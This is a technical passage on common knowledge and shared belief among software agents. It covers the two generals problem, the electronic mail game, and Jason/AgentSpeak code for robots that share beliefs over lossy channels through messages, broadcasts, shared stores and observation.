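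Two generals who must attack together, but whose messages may be lost, can never arrange the attack. If General A proposes to attack at dawn, A cannot be sure that the proposal arrived, so A needs an acknowledgement. General B sends one, but B cannot be sure that it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves by induction that no number of messages is enough. If no messages are delivered, B has never heard of the attack. Now suppose that k messages are never enough but that some plan works with k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must attack even if the message did not arrive. The k messages before it would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

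Each delivered message achieves something. Suppose ag1 believes b and tells ag2, both agents are sincere, and each adopts what the other reports. If B₁ and B₂ denote what ag1 and ag2 believe, a chain of acknowledgements works as follows.

| Delivered message | Belief it adds | Next belief, still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ag1 tells ag2 that b | B₂b and B₂B₁b | B₁B₂b |
| 2. ag2 acknowledges message 1 | B₁B₂b | B₂B₁B₂b |
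| 3. ag1 acknowledges message 2 | B₂B₁B₂b | B₁B₂B₁B₂b |
| 4. ag2 acknowledges message 3 | B₁B₂B₁B₂b | B₂B₁B₂B₁B₂b |

The shared belief is complete after the second message. Each further message adds one level of belief, and the sender of the latest message always lacks the next level. In the repaired plans, ag2's returning tell serves as message 2, and since ag1 never acknowledges it, ag2 never learns whether it arrived.

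### Why messages cannot create common knowledge

Common knowledge requires every level of nested knowledge, so no finite chain of acknowledgements reaches it. Halpern and Moses prove a stronger result for all protocols, including those that send many messages at once or run forever. They assume that the channel may permanently stop delivering messages at any moment, and that an agent that has received nothing for a while can never rule out that its partner has received nothing either. Under these conditions, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge then had no messages been delivered.

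The proof removes the delivered messages one at a time. Suppose ag2 received the last one. Since ag1 cannot tell whether that message arrived, there is another possible run with fewer deliveries in which ag1 has had the same experiences. If a fact is common knowledge in the first run, ag1 knows that it is. Because ag1 cannot tell the runs apart, the fact must also be common knowledge in the second run. Repeating this step leads to a run in which no messages are delivered.

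Generals who attack together must have common knowledge that they are attacking, just as the two robots must when they lift a beam. By the theorem, they would have this common knowledge even on a night when no messenger got through, but nobody attacks on such a night. So if a protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, neither will ever attack. Agents can still gain common knowledge without messages. For example, if they all read the same perfect clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

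Halpern and Moses show that even if the generals need not attack at the same time, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. If messages arrive with known probabilities, though, the generals can make it very likely that both attack, and engineers work with this guarantee.

### Certain delivery at an uncertain time

If every message arrives but may take any length of time, the theorem still holds, because an agent that has heard nothing cannot distinguish a slow message from a missing one. Limiting the delay is not enough either. Halpern and Moses give the example of two robots, R2 and D2, that both know every message from R2 reaches D2 either at once or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends a message at time t without stating the time.

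- At t + ε, R2 knows that D2 has the message, because the longest possible delay has passed.
- D2 can't tell a fast message from a slow one. If it was fast, R2 sent it only just now and will need ε seconds to be sure of its arrival. D2 therefore has to wait ε seconds after receiving it to know that R2 knows.
- R2 has to allow for the possibility that D2 received the message as late as t + ε and then waited. It must wait until t + 2ε to know that D2 knows that R2 knows of the arrival.

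Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. If ε is one millisecond, the robots complete a thousand rounds in a second, but they never reach common knowledge.

Uncertainty about the message delay is the problem, because common knowledge has to begin for everybody at the same instant. If every message took exactly ε seconds, R2's message would be common knowledge at t + ε. The same would be true if the robots shared a perfect clock and R2 wrote the time into the message. In practice, it is always somewhat uncertain when a processor started and how long a message took, and Halpern and Moses prove that under such uncertainty no new fact ever becomes common knowledge. Jason agents would have this problem even on a perfect network, since each handles at most one message per reasoning cycle and cycles vary in length.

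Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, treat this as a defect of the definition. It would imply that two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands have no common knowledge of their deal, because their brains process the sight with slightly different delays. Their new definition attaches knowledge to events instead of moments. When ag1 sends the message, it knows that ag2 will know its content on receiving it, and that ag2 will then know that ag1 knew it on sending, and so on without end. A note that a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver is then common knowledge between the sender at dispatch and the receiver at arrival. The definition requires that in every possible history either both events happen or neither does. Sending and receiving meet this condition if pigeons always arrive, but not if a hawk may catch the pigeon, so the new definition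 solves the problem of delay but not that of loss.

### Common knowledge with a looser clock

Halpern and Moses had already defined weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can reach. Their definitions keep the fixed-point equation of common knowledge, X ↔ E(φ ∧ X), but replace E ("everyone knows") with a condition that allows the agents to learn φ at different times.

| State | "Everyone knows" becomes | Where messages can create it | What agents can then do |
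|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge within ε | Each agent knows at some point in an interval of ε seconds around now | Broadcasts reach everyone, at most ε seconds apart | Act within ε seconds of one another |
| Eventual common knowledge | Each agent knows at some time during the run | Every message arrives, however late | All act sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each agent knows when its own clock shows T | Delay and clock error both have a known limit | Act when their own clocks show T |

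For the beam that tolerates a one-second lag between its ends, common knowledge within ε is enough, with ε equal to one second. To establish timestamped common knowledge, R2 can write in the message that it is sending it at time t on its own clock and that it will arrive by t + ε + δ on both clocks, where δ is the most by which the clocks can differ. T is then t + ε + δ. If the clocks agree perfectly, timestamped common knowledge is ordinary common knowledge, and if they differ by at most ε, it implies common knowledge within ε.

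Halpern and Moses prove that when messages can be lost, communication can't create eventual common knowledge or common knowledge within ε either. If a fact never reaches one of these states when no messages arrive, it never reaches that state however many arrive. Even an endless chain of acknowledgements in which every message arrives doesn't create eventual common knowledge, although it creates every finite level of nested knowledge in turn.

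Two agents can, however, arrange for both to notice a lost message. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, two robots with synchronised clocks each send "OK" at time 0. At each later tick k, a robot sends another "OK" only if it has received k so far. If one "OK" fails to arrive in time, the robot that misses it stops sending, and by the next tick the other robot misses one too. It is then common knowledge within one tick that something went wrong. Two robots that must both abandon a task when their link breaks can use this protocol, provided that retreating is safe.

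### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) constructs a case in which no finite number of levels of knowledge can substitute for common knowledge. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna, and the world is in state 1 with probability 0.51 and in state 2 with probability 0.49. Only Lizzi sees which state holds. Each player then chooses A or B. Suppose both get 2 if both choose A in state 1 or both choose B in state 2, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4, and all other payoffs are 0.

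In state 2, Lizzi's computer automatically e-mails Joanna's, and the two computers then keep confirming each other's messages until one goes missing. Each e-mail goes missing with probability 0.1. Each player sees only how many e-mails her own computer has sent.

1. Lizzi's computer has sent none. The state is 1, so B can't pay more than A and may cost 4. Lizzi chooses A.
2. Joanna's computer has sent none. Either the state is 1 (probability 0.51), or it is 2 and the first e-mail went missing (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). State 1 therefore has probability 0.51/0.559, about 0.91, and in that state Lizzi chooses A. Joanna chooses A too.
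3. Lizzi's computer has sent one and received no confirmation. Either the e-mail went missing (0.1) or Joanna's confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). With probability 0.1/0.19, about 0.53, Joanna's computer has sent none and she chooses A. Choosing B would bring Lizzi at most 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 4, which is about −1.2, whereas A brings 0. Lizzi chooses A.
4. Joanna's computer has sent one. The calculation is the same as in step 3, and so it is for every larger number.

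Both players choose A even after a hundred confirmations, when each knows to many levels that the state is 2 and that both would gain by choosing B. If state 2 were common knowledge, both choosing B would be stable, because neither would gain by switching alone.

The result depends on how much an agent loses by acting alone. If the loss were 1 instead of 4, and Joanna chose B whenever her computer had sent an e-mail, then choosing B in step 3 would bring Lizzi 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 1, about 0.42, and the argument could not continue past that step.

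Replies to Rubinstein replace certainty with probability. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, agree that perfect coordination requires common knowledge, but also study common p-belief, in which everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. With the payoffs above, choosing B is worthwhile for a player who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. The endless confirmations keep Lizzi below that level, because a message always gets lost and she can't tell whether it was hers or Joanna's. If her computer sent a single e-mail and Joanna's never confirmed, Lizzi would be 90 per cent sure that it had arrived. Her expected payoff from B would then be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, and Joanna, having received the e-mail, would know the state and choose B too. The players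 would coordinate better despite having fewer levels of knowledge.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If the chance that a message fails is below a limit that depends on the payoffs, the players can choose the riskier but better action. But changing the game doesn't always help. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and also when larger groups meet publicly but never all at once.

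*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) disputes this conclusion. Experiments with close variants of these problems found that many people act after a few messages, and Lederman thinks they are right to. A general who has received a fourth message can reason that any sensible person would attack after three, so the other general surely will. The proofs that rule this out assume common belief that both generals are rational, in the sense that neither would attack without believing that the other will. Lederman shows that the conclusion no longer follows if the generals believe in each other's rationality only to some finite depth, however great.

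In Lederman's models, it is still possible for one general to attack without believing that the other will. The same can happen with programmed robots. A designer can give Lizzi's and Joanna's programs the fixed rule "choose B if your computer has sent an e-mail", and the two will then earn about 1.7 and 1.9 on average, compared with 1.02 each if they always choose A. However, Lizzi's program acts alone whenever the state is 2 and the first e-mail is lost, which happens in about 5 per cent of runs. That may be acceptable for two robots searching rooms, but probably not for one that climbs into a burning stairwell.

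### Believing that a belief is common

The theorems of Halpern and Moses concern knowledge. Beliefs can be false, so an agent that trusts the channel can, as soon as it sends a tell, wrongly believe that b is common belief.

Halpern and Moses call such agents eager. R2 takes its message to be common knowledge as soon as it sends it, and D2 does so on receipt. R2 is mistaken until D2 receives the message, which takes up to ε seconds, but after that both are right about each other. Similarly, when a database has copies at several sites, the sites record a new transaction at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses call the interval in which the copies disagree a "window of vulnerability". If the message can be lost, this interval may never end.

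They also offer a test of when agents may safely act as if they had common knowledge. The optimistic belief is internally consistent if, whatever an agent experiences in any run, it could have had the same experience in a run where the belief is true. An eager agent that sends one tell and expects no reply passes the test, because its experience is the same whether or not the message arrives. It can therefore hold a false belief for ever without meeting any evidence against it. The plan that waits five seconds for a reply fails the test if the reply would always come within five seconds on a working channel, because silence then shows that something went wrong. An engineer should prefer this plan, because an agent using it may discover its mistake.

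### Choosing a depth in advance

Because of these results, Vieira and colleagues left common belief out of AgentSpeak's message rules. They point out that programmers can still build joint intentions out of the basic messages, as the teamwork systems GRATE* (Nick Jennings, 1995) and STEAM (Milind Tambe, 1997) did. Programmers who do this have to accept practical limits, above all a fixed number of acknowledgements.

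Vieira and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Joseph Halpern and Lenore Zuck for the claim that acknowledgements can simulate any chosen depth. Halpern and Zuck studied how to send a sequence of data over an unreliable channel, and derived a family of protocols by stating what each side must know before its next step. The sender repeats each item until it knows that the receiver knows it, then moves on to the next. Egon van Baars and Rineke Verbrugge later extended the method from pairs to teams, with a protocol in which one agent sends to a whole group over a channel that may lose and reorder messages. They proved that after k rounds the group has k levels of "everyone knows".

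### What a 10 per cent loss does to the protocol

Suppose the channel loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The repaired plans need three messages to arrive: ag1's tell, ag1's achieve and ag2's returning tell. All three arrive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The other runs fail in ways that depend on which message is lost.

| What goes wrong | Probability | Result |
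|---|---|---|
| The achieve goes missing | 0.100 | ag2 never replies |
| The achieve arrives, but the returning tell goes missing | 0.090 | ag1 lacks b[ag2] |
| Only ag1's tell goes missing | 0.081 | ag2 lacks b[ag1], and ag1 doesn't notice |
| Nothing | 0.729 | Shared belief |

In the first two cases, ag1 notices that no reply has come. The third case is worse because ag2 receives the request, adopts b and replies, so ag1's wait ends successfully even though one of the four labels is missing. This happens in one in ten of the runs in which ag1 gets its reply.

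If the agents send every message three times, each message gets through with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and all three messages do with probability 0.999³, about 0.997. This assumes that the losses are independent. If r3 is behind a concrete wall for a second, it may miss all three copies of a message at once. If all copies of a message are always lost or delivered together, the probability that all three messages get through remains 0.729. Spreading the copies out over time makes it less likely that they are all lost together.

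### Time limits, resending and duplicates

Resending only when no reply arrives takes fewer messages than always sending several copies, and it automatically spreads the copies out over time. Vieira and colleagues propose that the platform running the agents detect a missing reply and make the waiting plan fail, so that a recovery plan can take over.

The repaired plans are a poor basis for resending, because ag2's `told` note stops it from answering a second request. The two-message design, in which the request itself shows ag2 that ag1 believes b, is easier to adapt. In Jason's notation:

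```
+!share(P,A,K)
   <- +P;
      !ask(P,A,K,3).                 // up to three attempts

+!ask(P,A,K,N)
   <- .send(A,achieve,confirm(P,K));
      .wait(agreed(P,K)[source(A)], 2000).

-!ask(P,A,K,N) : N > 1               // no answer in two seconds
   <- !ask(P,A,K,N-1).

+!confirm(P,K)[source(A)]
   <- +P;
      +believes(A,P);
      .send(A,tell,[P,agreed(P,K)]).
```

K is a number that ag1 uses for this exchange only, so a late answer to an earlier exchange can't end the wait. The answer carries two formulas in a single tell, so they arrive together or not at all, and the interpreter adds them one after the other. After the third failure no recovery plan applies, and the goal `share` fails.

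The plans are safe against duplicates because a second request makes ag2 add a belief it already holds and resend the same answer, which never triggers a further request. Other plans in the program must also handle duplicates safely, because repeated tells raise repeated events under the 2007 rules, so a plan triggered by `+b` could run three times. If that plan opens a valve or sends out a robot, it should first check for a note that it has already done so, like the `delegatedTo` note in Vieira and colleagues' delegation example.

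An attempt succeeds if the request and the answer both arrive, which has probability 0.81. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.19³, about 0.007.

| Design | Probability of success | Messages on average |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired plans, each message once | 0.729 | 3.8 |
| Repaired plans, each message three times | 0.997 | About 12 |
| Request and answer, one attempt | 0.810 | 1.9 |
| Request and answer, up to three attempts | 0.993 | 2.3 |

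When ag1 gives up, ag2 has still adopted b in about 85 per cent of cases, because at least one request arrived and only the answers were lost. So ag1 should not conclude that ag2 rejected the belief. Agent ag2, in turn, never learns whether ag1 received an answer. A protocol with a last message always leaves the sender of that message uncertain whether it arrived, so the agent that runs the greater risk should receive it. Here that is r3, which climbs only after r2 has answered.

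Besides message loss, a missing reply can mean that the partner has crashed or left the system, or that its acceptance function has discarded the request. Sending more copies won't help in these cases, so the plans stop after three attempts. The time limit for a reply should allow for the partner's workload, since a limit that is too short mostly produces duplicates.

### Protocols that do not depend on order

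Reordering can cause errors even when no message is lost. Suppose ag1 tells ag2 that b, then withdraws it with an untell. If the untell arrives first, there is nothing to remove, and the tell then adds b[ag1], which ag1 has already withdrawn. A platform that delivers messages in order prevents this, but the error can still occur if the program resends messages, because a timer may send another copy of the old tell after the untell.

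One remedy is to make each step depend on what an agent has been told so far and never on the order in which it heard it. *Argus*, by Christie, Singh and Chopra (2025), and the earlier Jason+BSPL both do this with the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). A BSPL protocol lists who may send which message to whom and, for every item in a message, whether the sender must already know it (`in`) or creates it by sending (`out`). An exchange for sharing a belief could look like this:

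```
ShareBelief {
  roles Asker, Partner
  parameters out K key, out belief, out answer

  Asker -> Partner: request [out K key, out belief]
  Partner -> Asker: confirm [in K key, in belief, out answer]
}
```

The partner can learn K and the belief only from the request, so it cannot confirm before the request arrives. The word `key` marks K as the identifier of the exchange, and no two messages with the same K may give different values for the same item. An agent's view of the exchange is the set of messages it has sent and received, so neither the order in which messages arrive nor a second copy of a message changes it.

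Christie and colleagues give the example of an exam in which a teaching assistant needs the professor's grading instructions and the student's answer before sending a grade. In plain Jason, a programmer typically writes one plan for the arrival of each message and has to remember that the other may not have arrived yet. Under the protocol, the assistant can send the grade once both messages have arrived, in either order.

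Jason+BSPL connects this to ordinary plans. Baldoni and colleagues generate an adapter from the protocol. The adapter works out which messages an agent may send next, and the programmer's plans choose among them. For example, a merchant may send a price quote only if it has received a customer's request and hasn't already sent a quote for it. The second condition serves the same purpose as the `told` note in the repaired plans, but the programmer doesn't have to think of it. The adapter also checks messages for contradictions. A customer's acceptance and rejection both create the item `decision`, so if a plan tries to send both, the attempt fails and neither is sent.

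In a conceptual evaluation, they compare worked examples of a merchant's code with and without the adapter. They find that plain Jason mixes the merchant's pricing with the bookkeeping of the conversation, whereas the adapter separates them. This is evidence about how easy the code is to write and change, not about how often messages get through, and someone still has to resend a lost confirmation.

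*Argus* replaces Jason's message types altogether but keeps its beliefs, goals and plans. Christie and colleagues object that Jason's fixed message types tie agents together unnecessarily, and that its acceptance function is neither public nor part of the agent's beliefs and plans. A flexible protocol can unfold in a number of ways exponential in its length, so they provide a tool that generates Jason code to guide the programmer, as well as checks on incoming and outgoing messages.

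Under either system, receiving a message doesn't automatically make an agent believe its content. In Jason+BSPL, when Alice asks Bob for figs, Bob's belief base gains `request("Alice","Bob",1,"fig")`, which records that Alice sent the request. If r2 told r3 in this way that the stairwell was clear, r3 would have only a record of the report and would need to use one of its plans to decide whether to believe it.

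## Sharing through broadcast, shared storage or joint observation

The repaired plans share a belief between two agents. A crew of five robots contains ten pairs, so sharing a single belief takes 40 messages if every pair runs those plans. Other arrangements need fewer messages, but some of them leave the robots with fewer beliefs about one another.

| Method | Messages, 5 robots | Messages, 20 robots | What the robots believe afterwards |
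|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired plans in every pair | 40 | 760 | Each believes b and that every other robot believes b |
| Every robot notes b and tells every other | 20 | 380 | The same |
| A coordinator collects and reports | 12 | 57 | The same, but mostly on the coordinator's word |
| One robot tells all the others | 4 | 19 | Each believes b, and the receivers believe that the sender does |

In the coordinator design, r2 tells the other four robots b, each adopts it and tells r2 so, and r2 then tells all four that everyone agrees. The number of messages grows in proportion to the size of the group rather than its square. However, one missing reply holds up the last round, and the exchange fails if r2 does.

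### Public announcements

The last row of the table looks like the natural way to inform a group. Logicians have worked out when a single announcement is enough for common knowledge, using dynamic epistemic logic, which extends the logic of nested belief with events that change what agents know. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) defines a public announcement of φ as deleting every world where φ is false, along with the arrows to and from it.

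Suppose three robots don't know whether the stairwell is clear. The model has two worlds, one where it is clear and one where it isn't, and each robot's arrows lead from each world to both. After somebody announces that the stairwell is clear, only the first world is left, and every arrow loops back to it. Every path of arrows now ends where the stairwell is clear, so a single announcement has produced every level of common knowledge. This works because the model has no world in which somebody missed the announcement, which amounts to assuming that everyone hears it and that nobody thinks it possible that anyone didn't.

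Some statements, which philosophers call Moore sentences, become false when someone announces them. *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012) gives the example "there is a butterfly on Bob's head, and Bob doesn't know it". Once Bob hears this, he knows about the butterfly, so the second half is false. The group now has common knowledge of the butterfly, but not of the whole sentence. According to *True Lies* (2016), a true statement stays true when announced if it combines plain facts and their negations using only "and", "or" and "agent a knows that".

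The exception matters for agents that send each other beliefs about beliefs. If r2 tells the whole crew `unaware(r3,blocked(stairwell))`, the interpreter stores the formula in every belief base, including r3's. If r3 then infers that the stairwell is blocked, the formula becomes false but stays in each belief base until some plan removes it.

A programmer can run this kind of logic inside an AgentSpeak agent. Vezina, Schwarzentruber and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning About Uncertainty in AgentSpeak Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gave an agent a model of possible worlds, so that a robot unsure of its position on a map can check which positions are still possible. With 10,000 worlds, creating the model took up to 3,100 seconds, though a programmer can do this in advance. Updating it took 44 milliseconds for a change with one possible event and 95 for a change with two, and a hundred queries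 took 900 milliseconds. The model covers only one agent's uncertainty about the world and has no arrows for teammates, so the agent can't use it to work out how an announcement has affected them.

### Who was listening

Real audiences don't always pay attention to announcements, though the logic assumes they do. *Listen to Me! Public Announcements to Agents That Pay Attention — or Not* (van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues, 2013) adds a statement hₐ for each agent a, which is true when a is paying attention. Agents who pay attention come to believe what they hear, while the rest keep all their old beliefs, including those about what the others believe.

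In their example, Ann and Bill are having lunch. Bill has seen the weather report and Ann hasn't. Cath comes by and says that it will snow, but Bill can't tell whether Ann is listening. If Ann was listening, both now believe that it will snow, but Bill still doesn't know whether Ann believes it.

What Bill lacks is joint attention, which van Ditmarsch and colleagues define for a group G as

h_G ∧ C_G h_G.

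If everyone in G is paying attention, and G has common belief that everyone is, then p becomes common belief when somebody announces a plain fact p. It has also been proved that the announcement has this effect if and only if the group already has common belief that each member either is listening or believes p anyway.

A speaker can create joint attention by clapping, because everyone notices the clap and notices that the others do. If the speaker instead taps Ann on the shoulder and then Bill, both will listen, but each still thinks the other may have missed what the speaker says next.

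### Why a Jason broadcast is different

Jason's action `.broadcast(tell,b)` sends a separate copy of the message to every other agent. Each copy goes to its receiver's own inbox, and the receiver checks it with its own acceptance function in whichever reasoning cycle processes it. If r3 accepts its copy, it gains `b[source(r2)]`, just as it would from a private tell. Nothing in r3's belief base shows that r4 was sent the same message.

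*From Public Announcements to Asynchronous Announcements* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Fernández González, 2020) models the difference between separate and joint viewing with three friends who follow a television series. If each watches every episode alone, all of them know the plot but none knows that the others do. If they watch an episode together, its content becomes common knowledge. The broadcaster sends the same content in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the friends receive it.

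Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2025), in *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages*, describe a case where agent a has received the message and agent b has not. Agent a considers three histories possible: b hasn't received it, b received it first, or b received it afterwards. Agent b considers only one, in which nobody has sent anything. While r4's copy waits in its inbox, r4 may wrongly believe that r3 still doesn't know about the stairwell.

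A convention can supply some of what the broadcast lacks. If the crew always broadcasts reports about stairwells, each robot can carry this rule:

```
believes(A,P) :- P[source(S)] & teammate(S)
                 & always_broadcast(P) & teammate(A).
```

A robot that hears P in a broadcast concludes that the other receivers have heard and accepted it too. Four messages, one to each receiver, therefore give every receiver the second level of belief, that its teammates believe P, but only as a prediction. If the channel loses each message independently with probability 0.1, all four arrive with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66. So after about one broadcast in three, at least one robot does not believe P, although its teammates may think it does.

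### A store that every agent can read

The agents can also keep the belief in one place instead of sending it to each other. *Hive-BDI* (Barbieri and Mascardi, 2011) extends Jason to do this. When a programmer annotates a belief with `mustshare`, the interpreter keeps it on a server, in a store written in the coordination language ReSpecT. All other beliefs stay private. When an agent adds a belief that the store already contains, the server merges the two beliefs' labels. It deletes beliefs one source at a time, as an untell does.

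Barbieri and Mascardi tried this with simulated robots that map an unknown building. Each explorer maps the room it is in and moves to the next unexplored one, leaving a trail of digital pheromone, a mark that records who passed and fades with time. An explorer that finds another's trail follows it until the two meet. They then merge their maps and adopt a common coordinate system. A leader called the queen, which has no body in the simulation, coordinates the explorers.

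The case study shows that the mechanism works. Barbieri and Mascardi call the results encouraging but report no figures for time, messages or accuracy, so the size of any savings is unknown. They argue that a shared store avoids the bottleneck of a coordinating agent, although the server they describe is a single process on which every agent depends. When two explorers meet, they must also agree on coordinates before they can share beliefs about locations. Until they do, `wall(3,7)` describes a different place for each of them, and storing it once for both would give them the same formula but different beliefs.

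As soon as r1 writes `blocked(stairwell)` to the store, a query for it succeeds in every connected agent, so the whole group believes it, at least by AgentSpeak's definition. But r4 cannot infer that r3 has turned back. If r3 had already chosen the stairs, it will keep climbing until one of its plans consults the store again.

The labels can help if the store records the writer's name in place of `self`, since r3 would otherwise read r1's note as its own. Each robot that adopts b can then add its name, and after five writes the store contains `b[r1,r2,r3,r4,r5]`. Any robot that now reads the store learns that all the others believe b, but it can't tell which of them have seen the complete list.

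### Knowing who watches

JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with tools for programming environments and organisations, lets agents share information through artifacts. An artifact is an object in the agents' environment, such as a noticeboard, a counter or a door. *Multi-Agent Coordination* (Boissier, 2023) presents a model in which artifacts have operations that agents can carry out and observable properties that they can perceive. If r2 uses an operation to post `clear(stairwell)` on a noticeboard, every agent that has chosen to observe the board gains that belief.

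Because the agents perceive the board, r2's report reaches them as `clear(stairwell)[source(percept)]`, so a plan that requires the robot to have seen the stairwell for itself will accept it. It is safer for the board to display `reported(r2,clear(stairwell))`.

Robot r3 now believes what the board displays, but whether it can conclude anything about r4 depends on whether it knows that r4 observes the board. The programmer can add an operation that each robot uses when it starts observing, and which posts the robot's name:

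```
believes(A,reported(S,P)) :- reported(S,P) & watching(A).
```

Displaying the names can make the report common belief, beyond adding a second level of belief. Let ψ be "the board displays the report and the names of all five robots". If all five see the whole board whenever ψ holds, then whenever ψ holds everyone believes both the report and ψ. By the induction rule, the report is then common belief.

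In a running system this is only approximately true. Updates reach the robots at slightly different moments, and uncertainty about the delay rules out common knowledge in the strict sense. A robot's name on the list shows that it started observing the board, but not that it is still running.

The list also helps robots that don't observe the board, because they can use it to decide whom to ask. In *A Logic for Global and Local Announcements* (2017), outsiders who know which agents received an announcement know that those agents know whether it is true. Outsiders who don't know who received it also have to allow for the possibility that nobody received anything.

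### Group goals in ZooKeeper

Sometimes agents need to share only their progress on a joint task. In *Supporting group plans in the BDI architecture using coordination middleware*, Cranefield adds group goals to Jason. Each agent has its own subgoal, and the group succeeds only if every agent does. ZooKeeper, a service that replicates small data items across several servers, stores the state of each goal outside the agents' belief bases.

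In Cranefield's example, agents A and B surround an enemy from two sides and then converge on it. Each agent's plans record in ZooKeeper when the agent starts, succeeds or fails. A supervising process reads these records at intervals and checks whether the group has succeeded. The agents then receive the outcome as an observation. A group goal fails if some agent doesn't start within a set time after the first agent, or if results are still missing too long after the last agent started.

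When A learns that the surrounding move has succeeded, it can conclude that B is in position, which it must believe before it advances. It can also expect B to receive the same news eventually, but it cannot assume that B already has it. Cranefield accepts these differences in timing so that the system can cope with many teams and with network faults.

The delay can make the next goal time out even if both agents act correctly. The example gives the second agent five seconds to start, but ZooKeeper guarantees only that an agent's view is up to date within tens of seconds, so B may learn of the success well after A does. The time limit has to exceed the likely difference between the two notification times.

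Cranefield used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run, to verify the rules for two agents. It confirmed that the group succeeds if both agents succeed and no time limit expires, and fails if either agent fails. The rules treat the shared state as a single object that the agents update in turn, so the check doesn't cover the distributed implementation, and Cranefield had not evaluated that implementation's performance. Group plans have no contexts, because every agent would have to evaluate the same condition, which requires shared beliefs. Cranefield left shared beliefs for later work.

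### Inferring beliefs from what teammates can see

Agents can share some beliefs without sending messages or using shared storage. Ioerger's *Reasoning about Beliefs, Observability, and Information Exchange in Teamwork* describes two agents who plan to catch a burglar. One throws open the door and turns on the light, and the other jumps on the burglar. The second agent needs the light, but the first has no reason to mention it, since both can see that it is on.

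Ioerger writes Obs(α, φ, ψ) when agent α can observe φ in any situation where ψ holds, and defines it as

ψ → [(φ → S_α φ) ∧ (¬φ → S_α ¬φ)],

where S_α φ means that α perceives φ. The formula covers both outcomes, so one agent can conclude that another knows whether φ is true without knowing the answer itself. If r2 sees r3 enter the stairwell, r2 can record that r3 knows whether it is clear. If r2 later learns that it is, r2 can also record which of the two r3 believes. In Jason, two rules are enough:

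```
knows_whether(A,clear(S)) :- inside(A,S).
believes(A,clear(S)) :- knows_whether(A,clear(S)) & clear(S).
```

Evidence about what a teammate believes can conflict. Suppose r3 believed a room was lit, then walks in and finds it dark. Beliefs normally persist, which suggests that r3 still thinks the light is on, but r3 can now see that it isn't. Ioerger ranks the grounds for a belief and lets the strongest decide. The agent's own observations come first, followed by what the teammate can observe, the effects of known actions, inferences, persistence and finally default assumptions.

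If r2 and r3 stand in the same stairwell in full view of each other, each believes that the stairwell is clear and that the other believes so. They have reached the two-level state without a message, although the source labels don't show it. Ioerger's records don't go beyond these two levels, since each entry pairs a teammate with a plain fact.

Ioerger tested the method in a game in which two agents search a ten-by-ten grid for two ropes and a monster, the wumpus, and then lasso the monster together. The test compared agents that sent no messages, agents that sent every discovery the other needed, and agents that sent only the needed discoveries that the other could not be expected to know already. The results are averages over ten random layouts.

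| | No messages | All useful discoveries | Only those the other lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, sight of 3 cells | 85.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Messages, sight of 3 cells | 0 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Moves, sight of 5 cells | 58.9 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Messages, sight of 5 cells | 0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Reasoning about what the other agent could see removed more than half of the messages without adding any moves. However, the game suits this method because it has only two agents, the wumpus never moves, and an agent always notices whatever is within range.

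People can miss events that happen in front of them. In a well-known experiment, viewers count the passes in a basketball video, and about half of them fail to see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the scene. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, model agents who attend to some facts and not others, and who may assume a default value for whatever they miss. An agent who assumes by default that there is no gorilla will believe there was none, rather than have no belief about it. The paper repeats a warning from Rineke Verbrugge that a robot in a rescue team may wrongly assume that a human colleague has noticed a danger.

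Robots have the same weakness if their cameras point the wrong way or their software recognises people but not smoke. The context of an observation rule should therefore include what the teammate is looking for as well as where it is:

```
knows_whether(A,smoke(S)) :- inside(A,S) & scans_for(A,smoke).
```

If r3 is in the stairwell but scanning only for people, the rule doesn't apply, and r2 has to send a message about the smoke.

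## Keeping a shared belief accurate and ending it

Robots r2 and r3 share the belief that the stairwell is clear, and then part of the ceiling falls into it. Vieira and colleagues mention that shared beliefs can become inaccurate over time and that programmers may need further plans to handle this, but they don't supply any. Without such plans, a shared belief can remain after all the evidence for it is gone, even after one of the robots has withdrawn it.

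### What remains after one agent withdraws

Suppose r3 saw that the stairs were clear and then ran the repaired plans with r2, so that each robot holds `clear(stairwell)` with its own label and the other's. When r3 sees the rubble, one of its plans executes `-clear(stairwell)` and sends r2 an untell.

| What happens | Labels on b in r3 | Labels on b in r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | self, r2 | self, r3 |
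| r3 executes `-b` | r2 | self, r3 |
| r2 processes the untell | r2 | self |

Both robots still believe the stairwell is clear. The step `-b` deletes only the agent's own note, so r3 now believes b because r2 told it so. The untell removes only r3's label, so r2 believes b because of its own note. But r2 made that note at r3's request, and r3's observation was the only evidence either robot had. A plan in r3 with plain `clear(stairwell)` in its context would still send r3 up the stairs.

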